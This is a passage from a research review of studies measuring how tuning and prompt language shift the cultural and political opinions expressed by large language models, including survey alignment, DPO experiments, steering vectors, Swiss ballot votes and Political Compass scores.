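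In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open models to answer as someone with a particular job, rather than a particular nationality, and placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Most answers stayed on the self-expression side. Designers and counselors landed near Protestant Europe, while auditors and insurance underwriters landed near the Confucian countries of East Asia. The study has no survey of real auditors for comparison, so these differences may just reflect stereotypes about jobs. Landing near East Asia when told to be an auditor doesn't mean a model has adopted East Asian values, and the same caution applies to a model whose default answers land near Finland.

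## Comparisons of models before and after tuning

Comparing the same model before and after tuning can show how much of the lean toward American opinion comes from tuning rather than from the pretraining text. Researchers who did this found that tuning brings a model's answers closer to Americans' than to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Others found that tuning a model's political opinions in English also changes its answers in other languages. But the comparisons of base and tuned models mostly used English prompts, so they give little evidence on whether tuning makes a model's answers in different languages more alike.

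### The gap between the United States and other countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and seven tuned models built on them. One was Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose preference tuning used human ratings. Three others (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) were preference-tuned with ratings from GPT-4, and the remaining three were versions of these models with instruction tuning only.

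They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions with answers from all seven of the countries they chose: the United States, Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, Jordan and Nigeria. They read the models' option probabilities and scored them with one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Then they subtracted each country's score from the score for the United States. A positive gap means that the model's answers are closer to Americans' than to that country's. These are the gaps for Llama 2, in hundredths of the similarity score:

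| Country | Base model | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Ryan and colleagues summarize this as a fall of about 2 to 5% in agreement with these countries relative to the United States. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly, and the other models showed similar trends. The models' answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, but closer to Americans' in every case afterward.

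This is good evidence that pretraining text is not the only source of the American lean. It is weaker evidence that tuning gave the models new opinions, because the gap can also widen when tuning raises the probability of an answer that was already the most likely. Suppose 65% of people in country A and 45% in country B agree with a statement. A base model that gives "agree" a probability of 55% scores 0.99 for both countries. If tuning raises the probability to 95%, the scores fall to 0.89 for A and 0.76 for B, a gap of 0.13, even though "agree" was the model's more likely answer both before and after tuning.

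Tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer options, which may explain some of the change that Ryan and colleagues measured. The paper reports the gaps rather than the separate scores, so it is unclear whether the tuned models moved closer to American opinion or only further from other countries' opinions. The models are also small and date from 2023, and the questions were all in English.

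### Firmer answers that agree less with one another

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that tuning made a model's answers to different questions on the same topic less coherent. They had GPT-4 write questions on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights, and recorded whether each possible answer supported or opposed the topic.

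Their measure of inconsistency starts from the answer distribution that is closest, on average, to all of the model's answers on a topic. It then averages how far each answer is from that central distribution. With two options, the result is 0 if all the answers are identical and about 0.46 if the model completely reverses itself. These are the results for American topics in English, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3:

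| | Mean inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The tuned model was entirely consistent on women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia. The base model's consistency varied much less, with scores of about 0.1 on women's rights and 0.2 on euthanasia.

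The base model's steadiness may partly reflect a lack of firm opinions. A model that supports a topic with 60% probability on one question and 40% on the next has an inconsistency of about 0.07 by this formula. With probabilities of 95% and 5%, the inconsistency is about 0.38. Both models changed sides, but the firmer one gets a much higher inconsistency score. The human figure is probably too high for the same reason. The 84 American participants each chose one answer per question, so every change of mind counted as a complete reversal. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, and the difference between people and models shrinks when they use a measure based only on the chosen answers.

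Some of the inconsistency is also reasonable. Two of the euthanasia questions are whether it is morally acceptable and whether people could misuse it if it were legal. Someone can answer yes to both without contradicting themselves, but the scoring counts the second yes as opposition to euthanasia.

Moore and colleagues also tested whether models answered reworded versions of the same question consistently. Most tuned models were again less consistent than their base versions, though the paper's statements about Llama 3 conflict. Neither comparison covers languages, which they tested separately by asking the same questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The large models (34 billion parameters or more) were relatively consistent across translations, but the researchers do not report whether tuning raised or lowered this consistency. They also had no bilingual participants to compare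 the models with.

### Which stage of tuning changes the opinions

Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning, because Meta never released the version in between. For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues separated the two stages by tuning four base models themselves, all from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o labeled each reply as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with 92% of the labels.

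Instruction tuning had a large effect on the models' opinions, often very early in training. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points for the smaller Llama model, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks and answers, hardly changed the neutral share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues found the same leanings in the training data. Among the examples related to their topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The creators of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also learned opinions from the examples.

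Preference tuning usually had less effect. The researchers tried three methods. PPO is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO. With UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, the share of supportive replies changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
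|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference tuning as minimal, which seems to understate them. Preference tuning with SimPO shifted opinions on climate change more than instruction tuning on Alpaca shifted opinions on immigration. The paper's broader conclusion, that instruction tuning generally sets a model's opinions and preference tuning rarely overturns them, is easier to defend.

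The researchers also have a convincing explanation for why preference tuning usually changes a model's opinions so little. In common preference datasets, the preferred and rejected replies mostly differ in length, tone or style and take much the same position on the issue. To test this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive replies as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point. When they preferred the opposing replies, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's opinions a great deal when the paired replies take different positions.

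This may be why Durmus and colleagues saw no strong effect in 2023 when they varied the amount of preference tuning. It also weakens the case that American raters caused the American lean. If raters mostly choose between two replies with the same opinion, their own opinions have little influence. The people or models that write the examples for instruction tuning may matter more. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's replies are so often neutral because they came from GPT-3.5, so one company's choices can reach another company's model through the training data.

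Ryan and colleagues found something similar when they examined the scoring model used to tune Starling. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking of countries closely matched how favorably Americans rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But Starling's own preferences among countries stayed close to those of its base model, Mistral, and bore little relation to the scoring model's. Ryan and colleagues conclude that preference tuning has little influence on subjects that its prompts do not cover.

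Both studies used public datasets and fairly small models. If companies deliberately include contrasting opinions in their preference data, for example to teach a model to stay neutral on abortion, preference tuning could matter much more than it did in these studies.

### Models that moved in opposite directions

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested whether models put individual choice ahead of local custom. One might expect tuning to push models toward individual choice if it always made them more Western. In one scenario, the model has to choose whether a guest at a meal in India should wait for the host to begin, as custom requires, or may start while the food is still hot, as the guest prefers.

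Tuning changed the models' answers in different directions. Llama 3.1 8B became much more willing to allow the personal preference and Qwen3 4B slightly more willing, while DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B became more likely to follow the custom. Mistral changed more than DeepSeek, and its tuned version almost always followed the custom.

These results do not contradict the shift toward American opinion. An American could think that a guest in India should wait for the host, so following the custom is not a sign of Indian opinions. Ryan and colleagues also used different tuned versions of Mistral, and those moved toward American opinion on survey questions. But these results make it hard to treat tuning as having a single effect. Borah and colleagues suggest that training a model to be respectful favors customs, while training it to be helpful to the user favors preferences. They did not test this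 by varying the training data, but Bhatia and colleagues' experiments with WildChat and Alpaca make it plausible that different data would have such different effects.

### Tuning in English and testing in five languages

Most tuning data is in English, so its effect on opinions in other languages depends on how much the training carries over. Skills seem to carry over fairly well. Ryan and colleagues found that tuning mainly in English improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages they tested. Tülu's instruction data was 13% non-English, which helps explain its improvement, but Zephyr's was 99.9% English.

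In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested two hypotheses: a multilingual model may have one set of opinions that it expresses in every language, or a separate set for each language. Matching answers in English and German can't show which is true, because separate opinions can happen to agree. So they changed the model's opinions using only English text and then tested it in the other languages. The answers in those languages should change along with the English ones if the opinions are shared, and stay the same if they are separate.

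The first two rows of this invented example show the two predictions, as percentages of statements the model agrees with. The third row shows a possibility that lies between them:

| | English before | German before | English after | German after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opinions | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Separate opinions that happened to agree | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Different starting points that move together | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

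Before any new tuning, the researchers tested 15 models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that help voters find the party closest to their views. Nine models changed their answers too easily when the wording of the prompt changed, so the main analysis covers the other six. These showed no significant overall difference between English and any other language on a left-right scale, but there were a few differences on particular issues. For example, the models favored environmental protection somewhat more in German, Italian and Spanish than in English. Answers differed more between models than between languages, and they did not reproduce the differences that surveys find between national publics.

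Weeber and colleagues then used DPO to make a left-wing and a right-wing version of two of the models, Phi-3.5 (about 3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. The training data, all in English, came from political parties' manifestos. Each example paired a political statement with two replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing. For the left-wing version, the preferred reply was the one that expressed a left-wing position, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Each version's training set had 20,000 examples.

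The opinions moved almost equally in all five languages. The change was larger for the right-wing versions because both models started out left of center on most issues. After tuning, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, and the right-wing version of Llama 3.1 showed one, on expanding the welfare state. These results are strong evidence that these models don't hold entirely separate opinions in each of these languages. A developer who adjusts a model's politics in English will therefore probably change its answers in German and Italian too.

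But a uniform change does not prove that the opinions were the same across languages before tuning. In the third row of the table, tuning moves opinions in both languages by 20 points, so the gap between them stays the same. Weeber and colleagues found small gaps before tuning, so this matters little for their five languages, but it could be very important for Arabic or Chinese, where the starting gap might be larger.

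The models that the paper calls "unaligned" had already gone through instruction tuning. The experiment therefore shows the effects of further tuning, and the earlier tuning could explain why the gaps were small at the start. Repeating the experiment with base models would show whether opinions transfer as readily when a model has had no earlier tuning.

The test format may also have exaggerated the effect, because the models answered in much the same agree-or-disagree form they were trained on. When the researchers had the models write opinionated summaries instead, the right-wing versions wrote less left-wing text, but almost all the models still leaned left.

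An earlier experiment found less uniform effects. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, further trained mT5, a multilingual text model from Google, and tested it in 12 languages. The values it expressed changed differently depending on the test language, and Weeber and colleagues report that the language of the training text made little difference. Training generally brought the model's values closer to those in human surveys, but the correlations remained low. mT5 is much older than the two chatbots, and its further training used texts such as translations of the Bible and the Quran rather than explicit political judgments. Either difference, or the wider range of languages, could explain why the effects varied by language. Nobody has yet repeated the manifesto experiment in a way that would separate these explanations, for example by training on Korean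 manifestos and testing in English and Arabic.

### Value directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for shared opinions in a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. To find the direction for a value such as security, a researcher collects replies that express the value and replies that do not, and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first:

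$$v=\bar a_{\text{expressed}}-\bar a_{\text{not expressed}}.$$

The researcher can then add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model is answering a new question,

$$a' = a+\alpha v,$$

where α sets the strength of the push. This is called steering. If a direction found in English also changes the answers in Korean, the two languages must share at least some of the machinery for expressing that value.

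Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did this for ten values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They found one set of directions in a model's ordinary English replies and another in its replies to instructions to prioritize a value. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, as it answered Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages. The questionnaire describes people who hold various values, and the model rates how similar it is to each on a six-point scale. The table gives the average rise in the score for the chosen value:

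| Language of the questionnaire | Direction from ordinary replies | Direction from instructed replies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.86 | 2.44 |
| Spanish | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| French | 2.05 | 2.46 |
| Chinese | 1.37 | 1.49 |
| Korean | 1.29 | 1.95 |

Steering with the English directions worked in every language, and slightly better in Spanish than in English. The effect was smaller in Chinese and Korean but still substantial. A general tendency to answer "like me" could explain some of the effect, but steering also changed the model's free-form answers in all five languages. However, Han and colleagues chose the largest steering strength that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than five points, so the results show what the shared mechanism can do under strong steering rather than how much it influences ordinary answers.

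In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 12 values promoted in China, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, and built 14,400 dilemmas from topics in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it. Directions found with the Chinese dilemmas raised support for the values in all five other languages tested (Arabic, English, Japanese, Russian and Spanish). Xu and colleagues interpret this as partial sharing between languages.

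Their results without steering show why "partial" is the right word. These are the average scores for supporting the 12 values, out of 100, in four of the languages:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

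The two Qwen models scored similarly in each language, but Mistral scored 28 points lower in Chinese than in Russian. Its answers matched the Chinese values least when the question was in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect if they reflected the views of Chinese speakers. A possible reason is that Mistral handles Chinese poorly, since its training text was mainly English.

The dilemmas also test more than Chinese values. In many of them, the alternative to upholding the value is a short-term or personal gain, so the direction may partly separate dutiful from selfish behavior. Most languages have plenty of text about that distinction, and a model could share it across languages while still having different views in each on, say, divorce.

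Together, the two steering studies support the third row of the invented table better than either of the original hypotheses. The models have value directions that work across languages, but steering in the same direction can start from different default answers in different languages.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies reports the gap between languages for both a base model and the chatbot made from it. Weeber and colleagues compared five languages before and after tuning, but they started from models that were already instruction-tuned. The central question is whether tuning gives a model one view in every language or leaves it with a different default in each, and the most direct test of this is still missing.

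*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) comes closest to testing how tuning affects consistency across languages. It follows Llama 3.1 70B from the base model through the three stages of a tuning recipe called Tülu 3: instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At each stage, the model answers World Values Survey questions as a described person from one of 12 countries. The paper concludes that tuning erases variation between cultures. But this result concerns how well a model imitates people described in a prompt. A model could get worse at that while its default answers in different languages stayed as far apart as before. The base model also received the task as plain text to continue, while the tuned versions received it as a chat, so some of the difference could come from the format.

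Comparing finished chatbots cannot replace comparing models before and after tuning, because tuned models differ so much from one another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss ballot questions in four languages. The share of questions that a model answered the same way in every language ranged from 50.0% for a Mistral model to 97.9% for GPT-5.4.

Developers can train models to be more consistent across languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models' answers agree more between English and Chinese. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, this raised the consistency of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 68.9 to 72.3. But ordinary tuning has other goals, and the test questions had correct answers, unlike survey questions about opinions.

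The missing experiment could use existing models. The Tülu 3 versions of Llama 3.1 are available from every stage of tuning, and the World Values Survey has official questionnaires in many languages. A researcher could ask each version the same questions in each language, repeat them to measure random variation, and compare the answers with one another and with those of people who speak each language. Moore and colleagues may already have some of the data, since they list base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 among the models they tested in all four of their languages.

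The main difficulty would be that tuned models favor one answer more strongly than base models do. Suppose a base model agrees with a statement with a probability of 55% in English and 45% in Chinese, and tuning changes these to 95% and 5%. The gap grows from 10 points to 90, although the model's preferred answer in each language has not changed. A researcher would therefore need to report both the distance between the distributions and how often the preferred answer differs between languages. If tuning does give models a single view, the preferred answers should match across languages more often after tuning, including on the questions that most divide the countries where people speak those languages.

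## Evidence from written passages, ballot questions and political tests

In most of the studies so far, models chose from a list of answers, which few people ask a chatbot to do. When models write whole passages or vote on real laws, the language of the request still affects the result. The effect varies by topic and, in some tests, by model. Neither of the two main studies found that the effect follows the opinions of the language's speakers.

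### A scale made from the model's own arguments

For *Clash of Languages*, Alfonso Amayuelas, Efstathios Siatras and colleagues had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten passages in favor of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones for each topic in each language. One request was for a news article about climate change, focusing on mitigation and "supporting" environmental policies. The neutral version replaced "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

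The researchers turned each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Using only the 20 one-sided passages from a combination, they fitted a set of weights *β* that best separates the arguments for from the arguments against. A neutral passage with embedding *x* then gets the score

$$s=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta\cdot x}}-1,$$

which runs from −1 (like the model's own arguments against) to 1 (like its arguments for). They repeated this with three embedding models, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. The average for the ten neutral passages is the combination's neutral point.

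Each language has its own scale, so differences in general tone largely cancel out. If a model writes more warmly about everything in Spanish, its arguments on both sides also become warmer, so its neutral text keeps about the same position between them.

But the neutral point can also move when the neutral text stays the same. Suppose a reader rates passages from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully in favor), with these invented results:

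| Language | Arguments against | Neutral text | Arguments for | Neutral text's place between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Thai | 30 | 50 | 90 | −0.33 |

The neutral text is equally balanced in both languages. It scores lower in Thai only because the arguments against the position are milder, and so closer to the neutral text. This could easily happen in practice, because the researchers found that models in every language hedged more when arguing against a position than for it. The neutral point can therefore shift even when the neutral text is just as balanced.

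### How much depends on the language

The researchers divided the variance of the scores among its sources. "Systematic" variance here means the differences between combinations of model, language and topic.

| Source | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including how its effect varies by topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, including how its effect varies by language and topic | 1.4% | 12% |
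| Differences among passages within a combination | 88.0% | – |

Language accounts for about five times as much of the systematic variance as the model does, but systematic variance is only 12% of the total. The other 88% is variation among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, in response to ten different requests. The standard deviation among these passages is more than three times that of the effect of language.

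Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words hardly reduced the variation, so the researchers attribute it to the phrasing of the requests. Some of it is probably scoring error, since the scores for single passages correlated at only 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. Still, someone who asks a chatbot for one neutral article may well see a bigger change from rephrasing the request than from translating it.

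Almost all of the language effect depends on the topic. These are the neutral points for five of the languages, averaged over the 11 models, with each topic's average across all 16 languages set to zero:

| Topic | Arabic | Chinese | English | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.52 | −0.96 | 0.13 |
| Immigration | 0.43 | −0.32 | −0.45 | −0.18 | 0.24 |
| Healthcare | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.70 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
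| Public transport | 0.06 | 0.81 | −0.23 | 0.18 | −0.42 |

Compared with the other languages, neutral text in English leans toward the supporting side on democracy and the opposing side on immigration and healthcare. No language is consistently more conservative or progressive than the others, and averaging over all the topics would hide most of the differences. The researchers expected moral and political topics to vary more by language than technical ones such as public transport, but found no significant difference.

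The models also largely share the pattern. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's neutral points with a mean correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. The models' overall averages barely differed. Differences between models accounted for a small share of the variance, and over 90% of that share came from models responding somewhat differently to the same language.

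The differences between languages did not follow World Values Survey answers or broad cultural groupings. Spanish and Russian had the most similar patterns, followed by German and Portuguese, then Hindi and Swahili.

### The same translations for every model

Claude Opus 4.7 translated the short phrases that make up the prompts (1,770 phrases in 15 languages), and all 11 models received the same translations. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of these particular wordings. Agreement between models does not separate the two either, because a loaded phrase in Thai could push all the models in the same direction.

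Some of the positions are unclear even in English. On AI regulation, the models had to argue for or against "algorithmic governance", which could mean governing algorithms or governing by algorithm. On immigration, the position was "migration flows". A translator has to choose a meaning for phrases like these, so models writing in two languages could be arguing about slightly different things.

The researchers partly tested this by comparing synonyms. After correcting for noise, switching between neutral words such as "about" and "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. Language therefore had a larger effect than these small changes in wording, but not by a wide margin. The test also left out the names of the topics and positions, which carry much more meaning than these neutral words. An automated check for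 translation errors found few problems, but a correct translation can still have different connotations.

Human raters checked the scores in English, Greek, Russian and Spanish. Their ratings, averaged by topic, correlated with the scores at 0.51 to 0.77. But this check compares topics within one language, so it does not show whether a bilingual reader would notice the differences the scores show between languages.

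### Yes or no on 48 Swiss laws

Switzerland offers a test with professionally prepared texts. For *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the independent researcher Joel Barmettler gave models the official summaries of 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. The government publishes them in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. The models had to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of the German questions, which left eight models:

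| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
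| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer between languages on one of the 48 ballot questions, and Mistral on 24. Llama answered yes to 94% of the questions in Italian, far more than in the other languages. Much of its inconsistency therefore seems to come from a tendency to answer yes in Italian that has little to do with the content of the laws. Mistral went from mostly no in German to mostly yes in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The consistency figures leave out refusals. Counting them as no would lower Mistral's yes rate in Romansh from 82% to about 48%.

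Grok gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of votes, partly because it rejected nearly everything. A model with Grok's yes rates would match across all four on about 61% of votes even if its answers in different languages were unrelated. With GPT-5.4's yes rates, the figure would be about 13%.

However, GPT-5.4 may be consistent partly because it memorized the results of the votes, which could lead it to give the same answer in every language. Its German answers matched the real outcome in 97.9% of the votes. Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in how often the models' answers matched the outcome. But this comparison relies heavily on Command A and Llama, with only eight later votes each, so it doesn't settle the question for GPT-5.4.

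The differences between the models' German and French answers did not match the divisions between Switzerland's language regions. French-speaking and German-speaking regions often vote differently on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union. The gaps between the models' answers in the two languages correlated at −0.23 with the gaps between the regions' votes, which was not statistically significant. With 48 votes, the test had only about an even chance of detecting a modest relationship.

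### Why the two studies give different pictures

The study of written passages finds that language matters more than the model, while the other study finds large differences between models. These results are compatible because the first study compares where models place their neutral text, and the second counts how often each model changes its answer. Changing the language could move all the models in the same direction, but some further than others. In the first study, language explained 5.0% of the variance for Gemini 3 Flash and 12.6% for Solar Pro 3, a South Korean model.

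Differences in sensitivity to language are only part of the explanation, however. Mistral Large was the least consistent model on the Swiss votes, but language explained 7.2% of the variance in its neutral points, slightly less than the 7.5% for all models together. The yes-or-no format probably contributes because, as with single answers to survey questions, it records a shift only if the shift takes the model past 50%. A model with weak preferences will therefore change its vote often, even if it is no more sensitive to language than the others.

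The Swiss figures also reflect each model's general readiness to say yes. About 65% of the variation among the 32 yes rates in the Swiss table is due to the model, 4% to language effects that the models share and 31% to language effects specific to one model. Because these are overall rates, the calculation leaves out any effects on particular votes. Still, it shows how much of the difference between models comes from habits such as Grok's rejections and Llama's agreement in Italian. The neutral-point method tends to remove such habits by comparing each model with its own arguments in the same language.

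The choice of languages may matter too. Models have very little Romansh text to learn from, and the other study included no language with so little text. But Llama's largest change was in Italian, so Romansh cannot explain its results.

### Writing about China and the United States

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) also compares the effects of language and model, using more politically charged writing. The study took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. It combined them with everyday requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel, to make 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. Two American and two Chinese models answered all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each text as supportive, neutral, critical or a refusal, with finer grades for mixed texts.

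The table gives the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones, including texts that were mostly one or the other:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | 23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | 28 | −6 | −16 |

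On China-related issues, all four models were much more favorable in Chinese. GPT-4o mini's texts on Xi Jinping's approach to governance were mostly neutral in English and most often supportive in Chinese. The shift was larger for the Chinese models, but even Llama's balance rose by 17 points.

Lim and Röttger also conclude that Chinese prompts disfavor the United States. The averages support this for DeepSeek and Qwen, but the two American models wrote more favorably about US-related issues in Chinese than in English. This may be partly because the category includes topics such as China and Russia's growing cooperation against the United States, where a text can count as supportive without being favorable to America. DeepSeek and Qwen did criticize US policy on Taiwan more in Chinese.

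To compare the effects of language and model origin, Lim and Röttger calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the stances in the two languages, and between the stances of American and Chinese models. The divergence averaged 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin, a small but statistically significant difference. Language usually had the larger effect on China-related issues, such as China's handling of COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance. Origin usually had the larger effect on US-related issues, such as American influence in Latin America and US economic policy.

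These results qualify the earlier finding that Chinese models mostly answer values surveys as American models do. Answers may differ little by the developer's country on divorce or child-rearing, but they differ a great deal on Tibet or Taiwan. With only two models from each country, the study cannot separate the effect of the country from other differences between the companies. It also has no survey of Chinese or American opinion on the 60 issues, so it does not show whether the texts in Chinese are closer to what Chinese people think.

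### Disputes between countries

Models can also change sides in a dispute between two countries depending on which country's language the question is in. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models seven questions about such disputes in the languages of both sides. The stance reversed between the two languages in 18 of 49 combinations of question and model (36.7%). GPT-4o mini, for example, favored Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. The researchers took the majority answer to three wordings of each question in each language, so some of the reversals could be due to chance.

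Across the 18 translated issues, changing the language altered DeepSeek's stance on seven and Grok 3 mini's on only one. Models again differed widely in consistency when they had to take a side. The prompts usually asked which side was justified, so a model with only a slight preference could easily end up on opposite sides in different languages.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower test of ten prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty in English and Traditional Chinese. It classes 15 of 17 models as inconsistent, all except GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. The 15 therefore seem to include Qwen3 Max, even though it scored zero out of ten in both languages. Several Western models scored lower in Chinese than in English. With so few prompts, the study gives little idea of how large the differences are.

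Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their tuned versions in English, French and Chinese. The studies of survey opinions did not make this comparison. The models had to choose between countries in paired scenarios. After tuning, six of the seven shifted toward their developer's country or region. The French model Mistral came to favor France only when the prompt was in French. Tuning may therefore give a model a preference in one language that it does not show in another, at least in its attitudes to countries.

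### Political tests and debate statements

The Political Compass is an online test with 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It gives two scores, each from −10 to 10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Official versions exist in many languages, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used 14 of them, including Persian, Turkish and Slovenian.

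Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave the official English and Spanish versions to five models and repeated the test in French. In English and Spanish, all five models were on average economically left-wing and socially libertarian, but their exact positions changed:

| Model | Economic score, Spanish minus English | Economic score, French minus English | Social score, Spanish minus English | Social score, French minus English |
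|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 | 2.24 | −0.09 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o | −0.28 | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.32 | −0.10 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| Qwen | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Mistral | 0.13 | −0.49 | −0.07 | −0.69 |

The changes were large enough that GPT-3.5 was to the left of GPT-4o on economics in English but to its right in Spanish. A flaw in the translation cannot fully explain this, because both models received the same Spanish questionnaire and moved in opposite directions. However, the scores are averages over six prompts, five of which told the model to take on an Argentine political identity, such as Peronist. The scores therefore do not reflect the models' default answers, and the models may have understood these identities differently in each language.

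Weak language skills can also look like political moderation on the test. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's scoring formula and found that random answers put a model near the center on average. Always choosing "strongly disagree" gives a social score of about 4.4, which looks clearly authoritarian. A model that barely understands a language could therefore seem to have different politics in it. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages and also varied the format and wording. Language had a significant effect on the scores, but they interpret the shifts as measurement drift, not separate cultural outlooks.

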